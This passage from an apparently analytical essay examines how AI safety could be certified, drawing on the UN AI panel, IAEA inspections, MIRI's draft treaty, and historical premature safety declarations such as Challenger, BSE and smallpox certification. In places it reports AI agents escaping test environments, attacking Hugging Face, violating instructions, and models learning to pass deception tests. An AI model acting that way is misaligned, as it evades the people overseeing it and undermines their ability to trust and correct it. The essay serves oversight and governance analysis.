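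This looks more like caution about effects that are hard to quantify than a general bias towards reassurance. The scientists themselves left out the ice sheets, so keeping governments away from the text would not have prevented the omission.

The effect of a scientific panel's caution about AI would depend on which claim the panel thought needed proving. Hesitating to say that alignment is solved may cause needless delay, but if thin evidence makes the panel hesitate to call a model dangerous, it may help bring about a false declaration of safety.

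### The United Nations panel

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 members. He chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The Assembly appointed them to three-year terms on 12 February 2026.

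UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the result was 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. Ukraine was worried about the Russian member's ties to state institutions, according to Particle.news.

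The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, after the panel first met in March. The panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. The report concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is accumulating. Ten days after the report came out, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. In a United Nations press release (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two co-chairs, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

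The panel could work this fast partly because no government had to approve its text. As a result, no government is committed to the text, and the United States can disown everything the UN panel writes. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, can't easily disown an IPCC summary, because its own delegates approved it.

The report represents a "broad consensus" of the members, meaning they broadly agree with the findings but need not endorse every point. The panel sets no percentage, so a reader can't tell whether 25 members or all 40 supported the finding about control. A 95% rule would require 38. The lack of a threshold matters little for a warning, but it would matter a great deal if the panel ever reported that alignment was solved.

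Such a report would also make it harder to follow the rule against prescribing policy. If a law banned superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe, and governments relied on this panel to say whether scientists agreed, one sentence in an annual report could lift the ban. Companies and governments would lobby over that sentence much as they lobby over the IPCC's summaries, and governments would probably start asking to approve the report line by line.

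### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The British government provides the secretariat. The United States supported the first edition, in 2025, but reportedly declined to back the second.

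Writers with full discretion don't have to weaken a sentence to satisfy a delegation. They can also publish quickly, and they put out two short updates between the annual editions. But readers have to trust the people chosen to write the report, and a government that dislikes the conclusions can say it never agreed to them.

The two bodies are also less independent of each other than they look. The UN panel cites the Safety Report as evidence, and both are chaired by Bengio, who has signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. A developer unhappy with either report would use these facts to challenge it. But if Bengio ever announced that alignment was solved, his signature would make the announcement more credible, since he would be going against his stated worries.

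Neither body has a right to examine an unreleased model. Climate scientists can mostly work from public data, but much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that built them. The United Nations report acknowledges that even government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". The report calls for independent assessment like that in the drug and aviation industries, but the panel can't provide it because its job is to assess existing research.

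The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so its reports could be accurate about every commercial model and still omit a superintelligence in a defence ministry's data centre.

Members should be freer than a developer's staff to say what they think. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, have helped pay for the work. None of these funders looks likely to profit much from a false declaration of safety, but the members come from the private sector and governments as well as universities, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

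### How the atomic agency reaches a verdict

Under the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors start from these declarations. They visit, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind. For each site, they take the opening stock, add what came in and subtract what went out. The difference between this figure and the amount actually there is called "material unaccounted for".

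The difference between a plant's recorded and measured nuclear material is rarely zero, because no measurement is perfect. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as about enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, the accounts alone can't rule out the loss of 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors also have to use cameras, seals and extra measurements to help rule out such a loss.

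Every year the agency draws a conclusion about each country, and the wording depends on how much its inspectors could see. For many countries it concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It extends that conclusion to *all* nuclear material only if the country has also accepted a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, and the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. In recent years about 70 countries have received this broader conclusion. To reach it, analysts compare the country's declarations with satellite images, trade records, intelligence from other governments and dust that inspectors wipe from surfaces.

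AI auditors could adopt this distinction now. When they report finding no problem, they could state whether they examined only the models they were shown or also looked for others. Those are very different verdicts, and a company could easily blur them in a press release.

If the inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's board of 35 member governments. The board can refer the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

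### What Iraq hid

The broader conclusion exists because of Iraq, which had joined the treaty and let inspectors in. They visited about twice a year, checked the declared uranium and found none missing. In 1990 the head of the agency's inspection department called Iraq's cooperation "exemplary".

Iraq meanwhile employed thousands of people in a secret weapons programme, which it had expanded after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. It was trying to enrich uranium at undeclared sites, partly by an electromagnetic method that Americans had used in the Second World War and that most experts considered obsolete. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre that the inspectors visited, in buildings they did not enter. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to make a bomb from the declared uranium before the next inspections could expose the plan, but the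 Gulf War prevented this.

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only after Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council had given them the right to go almost anywhere. Even then, they depended on tips from other governments and defectors. When one team tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

The agency's measurements before 1991 were mostly right, but it had answered a narrower question than the one that mattered, and people read too much into the answer. Apollo's researchers at OpenAI could produce the same kind of result through no fault of their own, because they are allowed to examine only agreed claims, models and periods.

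The agency had the legal right to request special inspections at undeclared sites, but it had never used that right to look for hidden ones. Such a right is of little use if inspectors are afraid to use it, so an AI agency should make surprise visits routine from the start.

### A halt run from Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out the most detailed plan for an AI inspection regime in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. The paper's draft treaty shows what the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice.

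The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

It would also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that would take 27 times as much computing to train today. A cap on computing therefore probably could not last without limits on research, but a ban on research would be much harder to police than a ban on data centres.

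The plan's great strength is that inspectors would not have to judge whether any large model was aligned, because nobody would be allowed to train one. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body", so they give the agency a job it could do, which is checking that the ban is followed. Chips are expensive, and the United Nations report says that a single company holds at least 80% of the world market at several steps in making them.

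Inspectors would have difficulty counting data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that many modest data centres could train one model together, so inspectors might have to watch even small ones. They think physical inspection could substitute for monitoring technology that isn't ready, but they are less hopeful about checking models. Ideally, they write, an agreement might rest on international approval of safety cases, but they use the amount of computing as a proxy because the field understands AI safety too poorly. Even if a country could prove that it had handed over the right model for testing, the tests might not reveal what its rivals wanted to know.

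The hard judgment comes when someone wants to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, whose details they leave open:

- alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse are in place
- a single, globally monitored project would do the building

An Executive Council would decide whether to change the treaty. At first it would have two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree. A technical body could propose new limits on training, but either government could veto them. Other countries could take part in review conferences every three years and suggest amendments, which the Council could ignore.

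The halt would therefore continue by default, and neither government could end it alone with a false declaration. But either could block a true one, perhaps to give itself time to catch up. Because the Council must be unanimous, each new member would make needless delay more likely.

Two vetoes also protect people less if both governments want the same thing. Leaders who were tired of the cost, or who suspected a secret project somewhere, might agree to declare the conditions met. The voting rules would not require them to listen to the scientists, and other countries would have no vote.

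The inspectors might not be much help at that point either. For permitted runs, they would see all the training code and data and could test the finished model, which is far better access than any outside auditor has today. But these models would be small, so unless the technical body allowed exceptions for safety research, it could spend twenty years becoming expert on systems unlike the one it would eventually have to assess.

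### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would check whether a country met international standards for overseeing AI, and the country would license its own developers. Other governments could then refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries.

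GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that the model is based on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which checks how well countries oversee airlines and aircraft. Governments might accept this more readily than foreign inspectors in a company's data centre. The organisation would need fewer experts, and companies could keep their secrets in their home countries. The threat of losing export markets would also give the organisation more power than a scientific panel has.

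A certificate for a country would show that it had a regulator with suitable powers and procedures. The United States had such a regulator in the FAA, which still approved the 737 MAX. Even good regulators have no agreed test for alignment, so a certified country could follow every rule and still approve a misaligned model. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so it would leave out military projects, as the UN panel does.

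### What a great power can do

The usual charge against all these bodies is that a powerful country could ignore them or take them over. Both have happened.

In March 2003, after three months of renewed inspections, the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and American searches after the war confirmed the agency's finding. The agency had improved its inspections after Iraq deceived it in 1990, but its finding did not change the decision to invade.

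Governments have also tried to replace the leaders of these bodies. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani as head of the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. That same year it backed a rival to Robert Watson, the IPCC's outspoken chairman, after the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House to have him replaced. Watson lost, though many developing countries had their own reasons for supporting his opponent. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

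Weaker countries can defy an agency too if they are willing to bear sanctions. In the early 1990s the IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had understated its production of plutonium. North Korea refused a special inspection, later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the discrepancy, but sanctions were not enough to stop the government. MIRI's draft goes beyond sanctions and would allow cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. That might deter a small country, but using such force against China or the United States could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent.

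Inspection also has a better record with nuclear weapons than it would have with AI. The treaty exempted the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, so the IAEA has mostly inspected countries that could not build them easily or had decided not to. AI inspectors would have to start with the two strongest countries in AI. According to the United Nations report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%.

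Great powers have accepted each other's inspectors when both sides benefited. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from each side watched the other. MIRI's draft agreement borrows from such treaties by letting the American and Chinese governments check everything themselves instead of relying on an international staff. Critics could fairly object that this gives the inspected governments control over the inspections, but an agency that excluded either country would have little to inspect.

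Reciprocal inspections worked for missiles because both sides could see that a missile was gone. If an American model passed every test and China's experts still believed it was misaligned, another visit to the data centre would not resolve the disagreement.

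## Declarations of safety that came too early

Experts also disagreed about whether nuclear reactors, British beef and the space shuttle were safe, but people in authority declared them safe anyway. Those declarations went further than the evidence, as did two others about malaria and economic depressions. Official inquiries, scholarly histories and the original documents show a different mistake in each case.

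### A summary that left out the doubt

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely nuclear power plants were to have serious accidents. The study was meant to help it advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident. More than 50 people worked on the study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's technical advisers, had doubted that anyone had good enough data to predict such failures.

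Rasmussen's team started with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They estimated the chance of each failure and multiplied the chances along each path to a disaster. This method works only if it accounts for failures with a common cause, such as a fire that disables two pumps at once.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, published the study in October 1975 with a summary for general readers. In its press release, the agency put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. The NRC's chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

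The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study, and Congressman Morris Udall complained about its summary. The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the basic method but could not tell whether the estimated chance of a reactor core melting was too high or too low. They were certain only that the study understated its uncertainty. The study's data were thin, some of its statistics were wrong, and it dealt poorly with failures that share a common cause. The summary, the part most people read, conveyed little of this.

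On 18 January 1979, more than three years after publication, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. It also no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable, according to the statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979).

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape, and the operators misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency supply. Little radiation escaped. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts that the accident restored the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important dangers. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting those findings. People had been reassured by the study's summary and had missed the warning in its analysis.

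The summary may have been right that the risk was low. The electricity industry's research institute argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic, and American reactors have since killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal. But the NRC had no reliable basis for its confidence in 1975, and a certifier without one can easily be wrong the next time, even if it was right before.

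### Reassurance about beef

Vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in British cattle in 1986. A scientific working party concluded in 1989 that it was very unlikely to affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, wanted infected herds slaughtered, but a committee of MPs dismissed him as sensational.

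The absence of human cases was weak evidence of safety at that point, because diseases of this kind can take many years to produce symptoms and people had eaten most of the infected beef only recently.

On 20 March 1996, about six years after the burger, the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. It had found a new and fatal brain disease in ten young people. By October 2000, when an inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips published its report, the disease had killed 80 people, according to The Independent's *Portrait of a nation fed a diet of reassurances*. The British death toll has since reached 178.

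The BSE Inquiry (2000) found that the government had not lied. Officials sincerely believed the risk was remote, and were preoccupied with preventing an "alarmist over-reaction". They also had an economic reason to believe it, because one ministry was responsible for both supporting farmers and protecting consumers. That economic interest probably made the comforting view easier to accept and doubts harder to publish. The reassurances didn't protect the beef trade for long, since the European Union banned British beef exports within a week of the 1996 announcement.

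The reassurance also weakened the precautions. From 1989 slaughterhouses had to remove the parts of cattle most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord. The inquiry found that officials had not explained the possible danger to the people enforcing this rule. Those people therefore had little reason to be strict, and in 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses.

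### Twenty-four safe flights

In July 1982, after four test flights, President Reagan announced that the space shuttle would now be fully operational. NASA's managers came to estimate the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger disaster, Richard Feynman found that working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. The engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, those at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300.

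The officer in charge of launch safety found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed. NASA officials argued that these figures didn't apply because the rockets had carried no people, and that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The physicist Richard Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The clearest warning came from the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded them on several flights, which the designers had not expected. In one case the erosion reached only a third of the depth at which tests suggested a ring would fail, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The crack shows that the design has failed, even though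 the bridge is still standing.

Standards for the engines' turbine blades slipped in a similar way. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the engine that NASA wanted to certify. NASA then began certifying parts instead of whole engines, and limited the blades to the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Finally, it argued that a cracked blade wasn't a failure unless it broke. NASA had an argument for each change, but together the changes removed the safety margin.

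Before Challenger's last flight, shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster. The chance of such a record was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, and nearly 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated. The safe flights therefore favoured the managers' estimate by only about 5 to 4.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. NASA officials challenged the warning, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board. It had taken three and a half years to correct Reagan's announcement that the shuttle was fully operational, and the correction didn't last. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to falling foam, which had struck shuttles on many earlier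 flights without causing a disaster. Two of the programme's 135 flights ended in disaster.

Feynman found much better practice among the people who checked the shuttle's software. A separate group looked for faults as a customer would, and everyone treated a late error as serious. Some managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the programme.

### The campaign that had no use for research

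In 1955 the World Health Organization's member states approved a campaign to eradicate malaria, mainly by spraying the insecticide DDT inside homes. The campaign's planners believed they knew how to beat malaria everywhere, which was a version of the method claim, though nobody said it was already beaten. Trials had shown that spraying could stop transmission, and that malaria did not always return when the spraying ended. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) calls the planners' conclusion an exaggerated extrapolation from a narrow range of places.

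Critics at the 1955 meeting doubted that the plan could work in huge areas with poor roads and no public health service, and nobody knew what to do about tropical Africa. They also feared that people would lose their immunity and be in danger if the spraying stopped. Mosquitoes resistant to DDT had already appeared in Greece in 1951. Supporters thought this resistance was a reason to hurry, before the world lost its best weapon.

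The planners assumed that further research was unnecessary. They preferred newly trained staff to experienced malaria scientists, who kept adapting the plan to local conditions, and they abandoned older methods such as draining marshes. A regional director of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, promised four or five years of campaigning and three of consolidation.

*The Global Health System* credits the campaign with considerable success in 25 countries, and *A sticky situation* points to the "unexpected stability" of elimination where countries achieved it. But early success also made the remaining work harder. Heavy use of DDT favoured resistant mosquitoes, and support for research and training shrank because the disease seemed about to disappear. In 1963 the United States, which had provided more than 85% of the campaign's special fund, stopped contributing.

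Sri Lanka recorded fewer than 20 cases that year and was a model for other countries. Its surveillance system then failed to respond to four years of deterioration, and hundreds of thousands of people caught malaria in an epidemic in 1968 and 1969. In 1969, after 14 years, the member states accepted that some countries could not eradicate the disease soon. Donors lost confidence and interest, and foreign aid for malaria control averaged less than $20 million a year from 1975 to 1994.

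### Fifty years without a depression

Robert Lucas said in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his January 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, that the "central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes". Lucas had won a Nobel Prize for his work on how people's expectations affect the economy.

He asked what share of their spending people would give up to be rid of all the ups and downs in it. In his simplest model the answer is

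λ = ½γσ²

where σ is the typical size of the swings around the long-run trend and γ measures how much people dislike risk. American data for 1947 to 2001 gave σ = 0.032. With γ = 1, people would give up about 0.05% of their spending, and with γ = 4, the top of the usual range, about 0.2%. Lucas concluded that governments could gain far more from other reforms than from smoothing the economy further.

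Lucas's data began after the Great Depression, so σ measured only mild recessions. Even if each year were an independent trial, 55 years without a depression would be consistent with one every 18 years or so, by the 3/n rule. Lucas also admitted that economists lacked the theory needed to work out an ideal policy, although he had thought success was "just around the corner for 30 years". He acknowledged research that disagreed with him, including one study that put the gains from a steadier economy as high as 7% of consumption, though that result depended on a number with little evidence behind it.

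The financial crisis became severe in the autumn of 2008, and American unemployment reached 10% a year later. During the crisis, Lucas told Time that he would have written the address differently if he had foreseen it. He could still have defended part of his claim, because central bankers used what economists had learned from the 1930s, when unemployment reached about 25%, to prevent another disaster on that scale. But they needed huge emergency measures, so it is hard to say that the problem had been solved decades earlier. It is also unclear how much anyone relied on the address, so it barely counts as a declaration of safety.

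### Why failed cases can mislead

People remember declarations like these because they failed, just as they remember thalidomide and the 737 MAX. Some of the best-known stories aren't true. Many writers credit William Stewart, US Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969, with saying it was time to "close the book on infectious diseases", but Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013), in *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, searched newspapers, medical journals and congressional records and found no source for the remark.

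The earliest known version of the quotation is from May 1989, when a reporter at a conference on new viruses wrote that speakers there had cited a 1969 speech by Stewart. Three weeks later another newspaper put the famous words in quotation marks and said he had spoken them to Congress. A later book moved them to a 1967 meeting, but in the surviving text of his speech there, he cautioned that "warning flags are still flying". Other eminent doctors of the time did think that medicine had conquered infectious disease, but the legend wrongly attributes that view to Stewart. It probably spread because it made such a good example.

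Even true stories can give the wrong impression if they are all about failures. Suppose officials made 200 declarations of safety, of which 20 were false, and ignored critics in 16 of the false cases and 60 of the sound ones. Someone who studied only the failures would find that officials ignored critics in 80% of them. But of all 76 declarations where officials ignored critics, only 16, or 21%, were false. Ignoring critics would still be a warning sign, because only about 3% of the other declarations were false, but it would be a much weaker sign than the failures alone suggest.

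Some declarations of safety have been correct despite fierce objections. In 2008 critics went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The physicists who had declared it safe were right, and they had unusually good evidence because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions throughout the Earth's history. Similarly, the failure to eradicate malaria did not prove that eradication was a foolish goal, since smallpox was eradicated.

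Cases of needless delay are even harder to find, since governments rarely investigate them. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after Three Mile Island, partly because of cost. Pollution from the coal plants they kept running probably killed many people, but no presidential commission investigated those deaths.

A government could avoid some of this bias by recording each declaration of AI safety when a certifier makes it, along with the evidence and the objections. Researchers could then compare the sound declarations with the false ones instead of relying on the stories people remember.

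### What carries over to alignment

The five cases show some ways declarations of safety can fail, though not how often they do. Some of these apply to alignment almost unchanged. Few officials will read a developer's whole risk report, and many will remember a phrase such as "very low", so an outside reviewer should have to approve the summary's wording as well as the analysis. Staff who hear that a model is aligned may also watch it less carefully, as slaughterhouse inspectors did with spinal cord. This would be especially dangerous at a company that relies on monitoring because it isn't sure the model is aligned.

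The reasoning about O-rings is just as tempting with AI. OpenAI's agents have escaped their test environments more than once, and so far people have regained control each time. Each escape shows that the developer's containment failed, but the developer could treat the recoveries as proof that it can handle escapes.

The malaria campaign's spraying killed the mosquitoes that were vulnerable to DDT and left the resistant ones to breed. In a partly similar way, if developers train a model until it passes a test for deception, they may remove only the deception that the test can find. Resistant mosquitoes showed up when people looked for them, but a model that had learned to pass the test would look like a success. Alignment research could also lose funding much as the malaria campaign did, because donors and young researchers would have little reason to stay in a field whose main problem had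 been declared solved.

Lucas's mistake is a less exact parallel for AI alignment, because economists had at least one great depression to study, while nobody has ever observed a misaligned superintelligence. His earlier work offers a better lesson. The Mercatus Center's *The Legacy of Trailblazing Economist Robert Lucas* illustrates it with Fort Knox, the American gold store, which nobody has ever robbed. The guards may be why nobody tries, so the lack of robberies doesn't show that they are unnecessary. Similarly, good behaviour from a closely monitored AI is weak evidence of how it would behave without monitoring.

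None of the hazards in these cases could recognise an inspection or try to deceive the inspectors. An O-ring erodes the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. The mistakes still took three to fourteen years to correct, and the Reactor Safety Study was the only case in which critics forced a correction before an accident.

Society could also recover from all five mistakes. People died from BSE and in the Challenger disaster, but Britain could still change how it handled beef, NASA could ground its shuttles, and central banks could rescue the financial system. Most mistakes about today's AI models have also been recoverable, and developers can still learn from them. But if a superintelligence were falsely declared safe, people might be unable to correct the mistake.

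## Disease eradication: declarations that could be checked

On 8 May 1980 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the world free of smallpox, a disease whose severe form killed about three in ten of those who caught it. Governments relied on the declaration to end routine vaccination, so a mistake would have left more people unprotected every year. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since.

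WHO had given up on eradicating malaria worldwide only eleven years earlier, and many experts doubted that anyone could eradicate smallpox either. *The Certification of Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), a chapter of the official history, describes how WHO set out to convince them. Frank Fenner chaired the commission that made the final decision, so he isn't neutral, but the chapter openly discusses what went wrong.

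### A definition and a two-year wait

WHO's scientific advisers defined smallpox eradication in 1967, ten years before the last natural case. Nobody was to be ill with the disease, and at least two years of active searching had to pass after the last known case. This definition worked because no animal carries the virus, it doesn't lie dormant in the body, and people who caught it without becoming visibly ill were rare and didn't pass it on. Health officials had once hoped to eradicate yellow fever, but gave up after learning in the 1930s that animals carried it.

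Fenner and colleagues admit that the two-year requirement was arbitrary, but experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers discovered outbreaks between 10 and 34 weeks after they thought the disease had stopped spreading. The required 104 weeks was about three times the longest gap.

A person with smallpox usually infected the next one within two or three weeks, so a chain of infection that stayed hidden for 104 weeks would have passed through at least 35 people. If searchers had only a one-in-five chance of noticing each case, independently of the others, they would miss all 35 about once in 2,500 times. The chances aren't independent, because searchers who missed one case in a remote valley would probably miss its neighbours as well. But survivors were immune, so the virus soon ran out of people to infect in a remote valley, and somebody would have noticed it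 in a city.

WHO's smallpox staff came to think that one year without a case would be enough to certify countries that had kept up a good search. They kept the two-year rule anyway to be safe. If one year was enough, the second was a needless delay, though its main drawback was more vaccination.

### Checking the searchers

The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and survived, according to The Clinical Times. Health workers then had to show that they would have found another case if there had been one.

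In the last countries to have the disease, teams searched the whole country house to house several times. Each month, other staff checked their work by revisiting up to a tenth of the places searched, chosen at random.

WHO also paid for information. The idea came from Indonesia, where local officials had hidden cases because they feared punishment for failing to control the disease. Health officers in parts of India had the same fear. Once the government offered a reward, junior staff who wanted the money bypassed their superiors to report cases. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 for the first confirmed case anywhere in the world that had spread from person to person. Reports arrived from as far as France and the United States, but all were false alarms, and nobody ever collected the money. The reward also helped check the searchers' work. Its value changed over time, so the amount villagers named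 showed how recently they had heard about the campaign.

In western Africa, teams examined children's faces for the scars that smallpox leaves. Some older children had caught the disease before it disappeared, so a team that found no scars had probably not looked properly. Checking for scars was less useful in Somalia, where a milder form of smallpox left clear facial scarring in only 7% of patients. Health workers there took samples from people with chickenpox and other rashes. In 1978 and 1979, laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested nearly 9,000 samples from around the world and found no smallpox. About three-quarters of the samples came from Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia.

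### Outsiders who could go anywhere

WHO thought people would distrust a verdict from the countries concerned or from its own staff, since both had a stake in success. It therefore sent commissions of outside experts to examine the evidence.

The first commission, which certified South America in 1973, did a poor job. Brazil had been the last country on the continent with smallpox, and its government insisted that its own secretary of public health chair the commission. The members examined the records superficially, then recommended continuing vaccination as before. They were right that smallpox had gone, but their work gave others little reason to believe it.

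WHO chose an American chairman for the Indonesian commission the next year and invited Australia and Malaysia to nominate members, because smallpox from Indonesia would threaten those countries first. Both nominees arrived with strong doubts, and one thought there were almost certainly cases in the slums of Jakarta. WHO's staff welcomed their doubts, because other people would be more likely to believe a verdict that had persuaded sceptics. A senior Indonesian health official told the commission to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries". One Indonesian official still sat on the commission, but WHO rarely allowed this afterwards.

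A commission's members could spare only three or four weeks, so they could examine only a tiny part of the population. They judged whether the country's own searchers would have found a case. The commission could say that it was satisfied, or specify the steps the country had to take to satisfy it. A country that failed therefore knew what it still had to do, which made needless delay less likely.

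Outside commissions certified that smallpox was gone from 63 of the 79 countries that needed special scrutiny. A Global Commission of scientists and health officials assessed the other 16 from expert visits or detailed reports. Everywhere else, a signed statement from the government was enough. The Global Commission declared smallpox eradicated worldwide on 9 December 1979, and WHO's member states unanimously accepted its conclusion in May 1980.

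The certification process had weaknesses. WHO's smallpox staff decided when each country was ready for a visit, and they drafted the Global Commission's report. WHO also had incomplete information about China. In the mid-1960s, some people there still practised an old form of immunisation that used live smallpox virus. This caused outbreaks that WHO learned of only in 1984. The outbreaks had ended long before the Commission reached its verdict, so they didn't make the verdict wrong.

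### The virus in the freezers

In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease. She died the next month. A laboratory in her building had been experimenting with the virus. The laboratory's head, Henry Bedson, had served on the commissions that certified Afghanistan and Pakistan free of smallpox.

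The Global Commission treated the Birmingham cases like an infection brought in from abroad and didn't restart the two-year count. The written definition had excluded contained importations since 1971, and officials had treated a 1973 laboratory outbreak in London the same way. Restarting the count would have delayed the declaration until at least the autumn of 1980, so the exception would have deserved much less trust if WHO had invented it after Parker's death.

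Some experts wanted smallpox eradication to include destroying every stock of the virus. WHO decided against this because nobody could check every laboratory freezer in the world, so its 1980 declaration was true of the disease but did not cover the virus. In July 1978, at least 14 laboratories still had the virus. Officially only two do now, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, but in 2014 American government scientists found forgotten vials in a storeroom in Maryland.

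Rinderpest, a cattle disease that used to cause famines, is the only disease besides smallpox that people have eradicated. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization declared the disease eradicated in June 2011. One strain in East Africa made cattle only mildly ill, so vets also tested blood for antibodies. Vaccination produces antibodies too, so countries had to stop vaccinating, which left their cattle less protected, before the tests could clearly show whether the virus was still spreading.

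### A status that countries can lose

Measles is still common in much of the world, so a country can only eliminate it within its own borders. To qualify, the country must have no chain of infection that lasts 12 months, though travellers may keep bringing the virus in. It must also have good surveillance, as Ljunggren and Steenhuysen (2025) explain in *Canada loses measles elimination status after three decades*.

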